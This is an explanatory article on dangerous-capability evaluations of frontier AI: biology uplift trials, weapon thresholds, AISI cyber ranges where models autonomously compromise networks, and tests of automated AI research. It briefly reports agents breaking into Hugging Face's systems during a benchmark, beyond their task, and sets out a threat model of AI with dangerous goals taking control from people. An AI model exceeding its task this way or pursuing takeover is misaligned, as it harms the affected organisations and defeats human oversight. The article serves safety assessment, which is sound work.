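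There were other signs of a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. After the trial, they combined the results in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success less likely.

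So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 20%, but would probably miss a doubling.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety trials, missing a real danger is a bigger concern than raising a false alarm. They recommend recruiting enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. Active Site's trial was large enough to meet that standard. It provides good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not make novices five times as likely to finish, but it can't show that they made no difference, and even a doubling could matter if many people tried.

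The trial may also have missed some of the benefit because it lasted only eight weeks. A real attacker could work for longer and might be more determined than a student volunteer, as Ho and Berg warned before the trial. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory from the first day.

### How high quiz scores and modest laboratory results can both be true

The quiz and the laboratory trial both compared AI with the internet, but the internet was much more useful in the laboratory. SecureBio wrote the quiz questions so that people couldn't answer them by searching, so novices without AI were bound to do badly. Many of the laboratory techniques were standard, and participants could learn them from videos and published instructions. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

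The laboratory work also required manual skill. A model can explain how to keep cells free of contamination, but the participant still has to do it and might not notice the mistake that ruined an attempt.

The models made mistakes too. They gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The AI group therefore ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. In a multiple-choice test, by contrast, the right answer is listed and the model only has to pick it.

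Completing a long task also depends on more than one step. Suppose AI had improved only the participants' chance of growing cells, by the 25% seen in the trial, and the three core tasks were independent. The share of people finishing all three would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or from five people in 76 to about six, which is too small a change for any trial of this size to detect.

Participants may also have got less out of the models than an experienced user could. They had four hours of training in using AI and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. During the study, the AI group came to think the models were less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

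These explanations don't show what would happen with current models. The models in the trial are about a year and a half old, and newer ones might make fewer mistakes with materials or give better advice about photographs of a failed experiment. But even with better models, people would still need practice in the lab.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using old trials to estimate the uplift from new models. Researchers would fit a formula that relates changes in benchmark scores to changes in uplift, then reserve new trials for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift is high. This would save a lot of time, but it needs results from many trials with different models. Novices improved fivefold on the Virology Capabilities Test but closer to 1.4-fold in Active Site's trial, so a formula based only on quizzes could be badly wrong. Ho and Berg instead suggest repeating laboratory studies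 regularly, perhaps every six months.

### Why results for novices don't limit what experts could do

Experts already have many of the skills the novices lacked. Suppose finishing a project requires both a good plan and the skill to carry it out, and a model raises the chance of a good plan from 30% to 90%. For a novice who can carry out one good plan in ten, the chance of success rises from 3% to 9%. For an expert working outside their own speciality who can carry out nine in ten, it rises from 27% to 81%.

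The model triples the chance of success for both people, but the novice gains 6 percentage points and the expert gains 54. A trial with 76 novices in each group would probably miss the novice's improvement. In this example, the testers could easily conclude that the model was harmless even though it made an expert very likely to succeed.

Experts can also recover from a model's mistakes. If a model recommends the wrong material, a novice may spend weeks on a procedure that can't work, while an expert may spot the error immediately. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors into their plans.

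States and other well-resourced groups already employ such experts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic says access to the full abilities of frontier models could accelerate these programmes. In the formula for maximum harm, a trial with novices covers only one kind of actor in A′, and adding more novices would not cover the other kinds.

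### Anthropic's lower threshold

Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has treated its strongest models as having crossed the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which covers known weapons. It has since changed the thresholds' names and some of their definitions.

The evidence for Mythos 5.1 included two long virology tasks in which the model had to design a complex process from start to finish. Anthropic considered a score above 0.80 notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. It also scored well above the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

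Another test measured whether the model could design DNA that would get past suppliers' checks on orders. The model met every criterion for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work in real life. The automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that would fail.

Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model crosses the lower threshold, so it applies the matching safeguards as a precaution. This is sensible, but as a result the tests for that threshold now have little effect on which safeguards Anthropic uses. Once models pass the marks Anthropic set on the long tasks and the virology questions, those tests can't show how much more help each new model gives a novice.

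### How the higher threshold changed during 2026

Anthropic judged in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams produce novel weapons. The company rated the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model it released later in the year, did not cross the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In February, Anthropic had said that its best model at the time could not help such teams with novel weapons at all.

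Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also updates the threshold for novel weapons. A model now crosses it if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence currently prevents a well-resourced team from developing a novel weapon. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help.

The concern is serious because a model could make experts much faster, or help them avoid dead ends, without being able to replace any of them. A team that already has a specialist might do far more harm with the model than without it, even though the model remains below the threshold.

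### The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the higher threshold. It based this judgment mostly on experts' findings, though it also used automated tests.

Specialists in biological and chemical defence used a reduced-refusal version of the model to develop attack scenarios. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. The experts thought most of the scenarios were feasible, but nobody gave the model a 4.

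The three chemists disagreed. Two gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median rating is 3 and the mean is 2, so the result depends on which average is used. All the automated tests that Anthropic reported were biological, so the chemists' judgments were a large part of the evidence on chemical weapons.

In another exercise, Anthropic and an outside organisation, Frontier Design Group, studied whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had sixteen hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists.

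The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which reports came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, although specialists still noticed small technical problems that the model missed.

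This result is some evidence that the model could meet the threshold, which is about replacing scarce expertise. But there were only five teams, and a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily one of the world's leading experts. There was also no control group working without AI. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but their opinions are weaker evidence than a control group would have provided.

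Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to design a new or enhanced agent. The model contributed a lot to the choice of approach, but reviewers found large gaps in the plans and rated them only marginally feasible.

The model looked more capable in the automated tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a task in which a model analyses RNA sequences, predicts how well others will perform on an unidentified measurement and designs better ones. The company had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for biologists who use machine learning. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

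Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its average design score was above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and its average prediction score was above the 90th. One prediction attempt beat the best human, but an attacker would benefit from it only if they could tell it was the best attempt.

On a second task from Dyno, the model had to predict which modified versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble correctly. Using its own knowledge, it outperformed a simple application of a specialised biological model. Anthropic considers the skills tested by the two Dyno tasks necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological agents.

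It gave four weaknesses as reasons to keep the model below the threshold:

- **Few original ideas:** The model mostly recombined published knowledge and often returned to the same design.
- **Poor strategic judgement:** It accepted weak questions, presented optimistic plans and missed how errors build up over a long project.
- **Unreliable use of research:** It rarely invented sources but sometimes misrepresented what they had found.
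- **Poor technical calibration:** It gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses, and ignored limits on space and staff.

These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could help one, since a specialist can supply the ideas and correct the errors. Anthropic appears to recognise this, because it restricted access to advanced biology help more tightly on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than on its weaker models, even though it judged both Mythos models to be below the higher threshold.

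### What outside reviewers thought

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence in September 2026 agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the higher threshold. Their main criticism was that Anthropic's decision relied heavily on the subjective opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts.

Such a small group can rule out little, as the rule for repeated failures illustrates. If none of three randomly chosen experts gives a model the top rating, as many as 63% of similar experts could still do so, at 95% confidence. With ten experts, the figure is 26%. Real experts are not a random sample, and one who found the model extraordinarily useful might simply be wrong. But for a worst-case assessment, even one well-founded top rating would matter more than the median.

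Because a larger panel would be slow and expensive to run for every model, the reviewers also wanted developers and outside groups to create more automated tests of the specific obstacles attackers face. They found no sign that Anthropic had added a new automated test for the higher threshold since May 2026.

The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had used too little computing on the RNA task. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of working time with its tools and one million tokens, which cost about $50 at list prices. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget, show how scores change as the budget grows, or justify the limit.

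Even a computing budget equal to the cost of a human would not make this a worst-case test, because the threshold is about a well-resourced team. Such a team could spend thousands of times as much on computing if that produced better designs. The budget at which scores stop rising would be more useful, but Anthropic did not report it.

Some of Anthropic's own results support the reviewers' suspicion. In another version of the task, Mythos 5.1 could read eight graded reports on an earlier model's attempts, and had two million tokens and 24 hours of working time. Its scores rose on every measure. We can't tell whether the reports or the larger budget raised the scores, but the basic version clearly did not show the model's best performance.

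However, a higher score on the RNA task might not have changed the decision, because Anthropic based it mainly on the model's weak ideas and poor judgement. Anthropic says better prompts and scaffolds reduced some of the model's weaknesses, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort. It also admits that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult even for experienced researchers.

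Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the reduced-refusal version the experts used than in the final model. This made the company modestly less confident in its assessment. In this case, removing refusals may have made the model look less capable.

### Later models

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next two models. Its September 22 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and has not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

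Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the Fable version, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from a larger version of the team exercise. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in sixteen hours without the model. The graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

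If sixteen hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that Mythos 5.2 made the teams about 7.5 times as fast. This figure is rough because the graders were guessing how long the work would take and nobody ran the exercise without AI. No report has yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still rated its ideas as more original than they were. Even so, a model that speeds up a capable team this much could be dangerous without replacing any of its members.

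Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the higher threshold, but he wanted Anthropic to say what result would have shown that it had. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's methods would detect the change in advance.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how much a model reduces the obstacles attackers face. Anthropic could then decide in advance what it would do if the graders' estimate rose from 8 days to 15, as it did in less than two months.

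## Do cyber tests reach the worst case?

Testers can let a model attack real software, though they can't let it make a dangerous virus. A copy of a program on an isolated computer has the same flaws as the copies that banks and hospitals use. A model can also carry out a whole attack itself by typing commands, so testers don't have to recruit novices and wait weeks for cells to grow. They can check automatically whether the attack worked, reset the computer and run the test again.

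Testers can quickly copy an entire computer network and repeat a test on the copy as often as they like. In most cyber tests, though, nobody is using or defending the copied network.

### Short hacking puzzles

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. They are quick to run and easy to grade, but they have become too easy for newer models. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models improved from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI later switched to 63 harder challenges that its GPT-5.3-Codex model had seldom solved, even with a lot of computing power. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

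Models have also reached high scores on other test sets. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used benchmark. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time when AISI tested it a year later. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% in July.

Scores from different months are not strictly comparable. AISI's score for GPT-5.5 was 71.4% in the results covered by Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but 85% in the comparison OpenAI published in July. The model had the same name both times, so the tasks or settings had probably changed.

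Puzzles also leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on why the institute started building its own simulated networks, Ghanem (2025) criticised puzzles as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. A puzzle solver also knows there is a flaw to find, because someone put it there.

### Benchmarks of real software flaws

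Testers have therefore moved on to flaws in software that people use. The table shows six of these tests. Irregular runs FrontierCyber, and OpenAI used the other five on GPT-5.6.

| Test | What the model gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | A web application with a real flaw, but no source code or description of the flaw | Find the flaw and exploit it |
| SEC-bench Pro | Old code from a browser's JavaScript engine and a broad hint | Find the flaw and trigger it |
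| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with their fixes | Gain as much control as possible, with credit for each stage |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, with an input that triggers each one | Turn the flaw into a working attack |
| VulnLMP | Current, well-protected software that many people use | Find unknown flaws and build working attacks |
| FrontierCyber | Current commercial software and hardware | Meet a security objective, with no planted flaw |

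Tests that use known software flaws can overstate a model's ability, because the flaws may have appeared in its training data. They can also understate the harm it could do. ExploitGym gives credit only if a model reaches the goal by exploiting the intended flaw, which is a sensible way to measure one skill. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running ExploitGym at the time, and a break-in like that earns no credit, so the benchmark's score would not reflect the most harmful thing those agents did.

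A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so VulnLMP and FrontierCyber avoid the first problem. They also come very close to measuring the harmful ability itself, since a criminal could use a working attack on current software. But when a model fails, testers can't tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none within reach, because nobody has a list of the flaws that remain in a well-protected browser.

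### AISI's cyber ranges

Exploiting a flaw in one program is usually only part of an attack on an organisation. The attacker still has to move between machines, find what is valuable and recover when something goes wrong. AISI tests these abilities with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own.

One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI deliberately left a route for models to find. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32.

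| Range | Type of network | Results up to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weak defences | GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Company with some extra protection, such as anti-virus software on every machine | GPT-5.5 reached step 21 of 23 once in 10 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol three times, and neither finished |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | GPT-5.5 did not finish |

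A newer version of Mythos then cleared every range AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

AISI had not expected such fast progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute raised its estimate of the growth in time horizons, the length of hacking task that models can do reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it changed the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend.

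Still, finishing The Last Ones was only limited evidence that a model could attack real companies. AISI judged in July that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone told it to attack. The test networks were simpler and smaller than real ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant an attack path through it. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team writes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2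 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in such a network by themselves.

On December 1, AISI published the results for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
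| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different job from passing it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

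Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this particular network. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the lowest p compatible with the result at 95% confidence is:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 78\%$$

The models also went beyond applying known techniques. AISI said they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

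AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what somebody could do with the public version. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers may not have to wait long for a similar model without safeguards. AISI estimated in 2025 that models with downloadable weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, and the gap had since narrowed, though it cautioned that this might not hold for the latest jumps.

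AISI also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside and much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

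The lack of internet access made the task harder because the models couldn't look anything up or download tools. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the models can probably do more. It has not yet run Zero Energy on other companies' models, so nobody can use it to compare Astra with Anthropic's Mythos.

### Does Astra meet OpenAI's definition of Critical?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, three months before AISI published its results. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. It meets the exploit condition if it can find software flaws unknown to the developers and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It meets the attack condition if it can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a hardened target from start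 to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI's evidence was mostly about the exploit condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a similar benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. During this test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

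In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

| Part of the definition | Main evidence | Did anyone test it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit condition: working attacks on unknown flaws | Attacks on a browser and an operating system | Yes |
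| Exploit condition: "many" critical systems | Unknown flaws in a small number of products | No, OpenAI inferred it |
| Exploit condition: no human intervention | Automated tests, and assessments led by experts | Partly |
| Attack condition: a new attack from a high-level goal | Success on Zero Energy | Yes, but only after OpenAI's rating |
| Attack condition: from start to finish | The same runs, which began with some internal access | Partly |
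| Attack condition: a hardened target | Zero Energy had strong controls but no active defenders | Partly |

The word "many" requires the biggest inference. Browsers and operating systems are part of many critical systems, so a flaw in either could affect many of them. But a hospital or a power station also runs specialised software and equipment, and a model that can attack browsers may not be able to attack those.

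OpenAI also claimed less than the definition requires. It said that Astra could find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step", whereas the definition rules out any human intervention. If experts chose the targets and redirected the model when it got stuck, the assessment showed what a skilled person could do with Astra rather than what Astra could do alone. The first ability is arguably more relevant to estimating the worst case.

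Irregular's test results are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had not, including one that would let an attacker run commands on a widely used database server. It also found one in a common browser, but for that task Irregular had disabled a protective barrier that an attacker would normally also have to get past. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

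This appears to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra defeated a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have elicited more of the model's capability than Irregular's automated setup did. For a worst-case assessment, OpenAI's successes should count for more than Irregular's failures, if those successes are genuine.

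A model needs to meet only one of the conditions, so the rating can be right despite the weaknesses in the evidence for "many" critical systems. Zero Energy tested most of the attack condition directly, and AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating for both Astra models. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in its November 17 system card. The rating looks right, but OpenAI had to rely more on inference when it first gave the rating than it would today.

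### How long GPT-5.6 Sol's ceiling lasted

On July 9, less than eight weeks before Astra's rating, OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol reached High but not Critical. It based this mainly on VulnLMP, a serious attempt to rule out Critical capability. OpenAI gave the model a lot of compute and let it pursue many lines of investigation at once for days. Sol found real flaws in well-protected software and got further with one of them than GPT-5.5 had. But it never produced a complete working attack, mostly because it was bad at judging which leads deserved more work.

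OpenAI applied the same conclusion to the two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family, reasoning that they were less capable. It had also seen AISI's finding that Sol could not finish Doing Life, and Irregular's finding that Sol still struggled with hardened targets and with organising a long attack.

Zero Energy gives some support to that judgement, since Sol failed every attempt. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the result is not proof. OpenAI may have been right about Sol, but by August it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical.

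When a task has many steps, a model can go very quickly from almost never completing it to almost always completing it. Suppose a network takes 20 steps to compromise, and a model has a chance r of getting past each step, after any retries. If the steps are independent, its chance of compromising the network is r²⁰.

| Chance of getting past each step | Chance of finishing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
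| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 99% has not changed drastically, but it goes from almost certainly failing the range to probably completing it. Testers who record only whether a model finished will get little warning of this jump. They can get more by recording how far it went, as AISI did when it noted that Sol had reached step 21 of 23 on Doing Life. That is harder on a range like Zero Energy, which has no planned route and so no fixed list of steps to count.

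Zero Energy, by contrast, is now too easy for two models, which succeed every time. It can still show that one is faster and cheaper than the other, but not how much harder a network would have to be to stop them. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, but the models beat it the first time AISI used it.

### What a range leaves out

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI therefore can't tell from these runs whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network. Active defenders could make attacks much less likely to succeed, because an attacker has to go unnoticed at every step. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, like the one in The Last Ones, and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. Even if the model makes no mistakes, the attack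 has a 0.95³², or about 19%, chance of succeeding. If defenders have a 1% chance at each step, the attack's chance of succeeding is about 72%.

Irregular's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra is weak at evading detection. On Irregular's shorter tasks, it succeeded every time at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra's large gains in other areas did not extend to evasion, so it might do much worse on a range with active defenders. But AISI's earlier ranges did not penalise models for setting off alerts, and a model with no reason to avoid detection may be capable of more stealth than it shows.

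The range also had no real users. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a sceptical response to AISI's April results, argues that the most common and successful attacks exploit people more than technical flaws, citing the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Co-op and M&S and the carmaker JLR. A model that excels at finding software flaws may therefore add less to real attacks than its scores suggest.

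But Bowley's point can also make the risk look larger. If deceiving an employee is often the easiest way in, a network without employees lacks the route a capable attacker would probably choose. A model that writes convincing messages could then be more dangerous than its results on the range indicate. OpenAI's framework mentions deceiving people as part of a long autonomous attack, but OpenAI put that ability in a research category, so no cybersecurity threshold depends on it.

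The ranges also don't measure what a skilled team could do with a model. The Astra models worked alone from a high-level goal. That setup is close to the worst case for an attacker with no expertise, who could do little more than state the goal and pay for the computing. Experienced hackers could do more with the same model, for instance by dealing with defenders themselves.

Each run also covers only one target. At a median cost of $168, somebody could attack 100 networks like Zero Energy for about $17,000. If active defenders reduced the success rate to 19%, the attacker would still get into about 19 of them. Real attacks would not be independent, because the first victims might warn the others and software makers might fix the flaw. But one successful attack could also make later ones easier. Once a model has found a flaw in a popular database, for instance, it can reuse the same attack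 against every organisation that runs an unpatched copy. OpenAI's High threshold is largely about this kind of scale, but a range measures the success rate against one network and doesn't estimate how many networks would be attacked.

Finally, taking control of a network doesn't necessarily cause harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. A company with good backups might recover from a complete break-in within days, but the same break-in could be far more destructive at a firm that supplies software to thousands of others or controls part of an electricity grid. Cooling Tower comes closer to physical harm than AISI's other ranges because it simulates an industrial control system. However, the damage from losing control of a real plant also depends on its safety equipment, whether its staff can run it by hand, and how long people can go without what it produces.

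## How is AI research ability judged once models pass the tests?

When models beat a cyber range, AISI can build a harder one. Tests of AI research are more difficult to extend, because the next step up from a demanding research task is a real project, which may take a team months and have no agreed right answer. By early 2026, Anthropic's best model scored near the maximum on many of the company's research tasks. Anthropic has since relied more on its staff's opinions and on measurements of how fast its models are improving.

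### Why automated research counts as dangerous

Anthropic explained in its February risk report why it treats a model's ability to train a better model as dangerous, even though doing so doesn't itself hurt anyone. A government that pulled far ahead through automated research could gain an overwhelming advantage in war or surveillance. AI systems with dangerous goals could use technologies they invented to take control from people. And if AI systems automated AI research itself, progress could become so fast that many other dangers arrived early. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate take months.

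Anthropic had no agreed estimate of how likely this is. Its best guess was that automated research is the threat most likely to transform the world, and that the stakes could be several times those of any other threat in the report. But most of the harm would come from what people or later models did with the results. Testers can't observe that in advance, so they measure how much research a model can do and infer the harm from that.

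### What happens when a model passes nearly every task

Early tests gave models small pieces of a researcher's job, each with a clear goal and a score. One example is METR's RE-Bench, on which Anthropic and METR got such different results from the same model. In one of Anthropic's own task sets, a model improves machine-learning code and trains small models. Another includes scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers have worked on.

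In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put bounded tasks on a common scale by measuring models' time horizons at a 50% success rate. AISI uses the same measure for hacking, but at 80%. Researchers can use this scale to track progress across many models, but only while the test still contains tasks that the models fail.

For example, suppose a model with a time horizon of h hours has a probability of h/(h + t) of completing a task that takes a person t hours. Suppose also that a test has equal numbers of tasks that take one, two, four and eight hours.

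| Time horizon | Average score |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 71% |
| 80 hours | 96% |
| 800 hours | 99.5% |

The first tenfold improvement in horizon adds about 24 points to the score, and the next adds only 4. On a 100-task test, a model with an 80-hour horizon fails about four tasks and a model with an 800-hour horizon fails one or none. A few faulty tasks could easily hide that difference, even though the first model can handle about two weeks of work and the second about five months.

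A saturated test still gives a lower bound on ability, since both models can clearly do most eight-hour tasks, but it can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. METR has had a similar problem with publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6

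Anthropic concluded in its February report that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all of the company's AI research. Anthropic gave five pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Second internal set of research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the rule-out mark of 0.6 |
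| Survey of 16 technical staff | No one thought the model met the threshold, according to Anthropic |
| Pace of improvement from model to model | Fairly steady, but Anthropic had low confidence in this |

The person who designed the second set had chosen 0.6 as the score below which a model could not match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored above that, so Anthropic could not use the test to rule out that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher, although the score didn't prove that it was. The decision therefore depended mostly on the survey.

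Anthropic asked its staff whether better scaffolds and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The staff reported that the model could not manage itself through a week of ambiguous work, knew too little about the organisation to set priorities, and was bad at revising plans when it learned something new. A bounded task can easily miss these gaps because the tester has already chosen the goal and supplied the background, so Anthropic had good reason to ask people who used the model.

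The same staff estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done. A critic quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argued that figures like these, combined with nearly saturated tests, do little to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research. A commenter objected that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Both points are reasons not to rely on the survey, since it could be wrong in either direction.

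### METR's review of the February report

In a review of Anthropic's argument published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR explained its reasons in more detail in an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

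One serious problem was the choice of answers. The lowest probability that staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% had to tick the same box. If all sixteen had thought it was 49%, they would have unanimously answered "Unlikely" while believing there was a nearly even chance that the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

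METR also doubted that staff could answer the question accurately. In earlier trials with software developers, it had found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. Anthropic's question was harder still, because staff had to predict what the model could do with better tools, and some of them had hardly used it.

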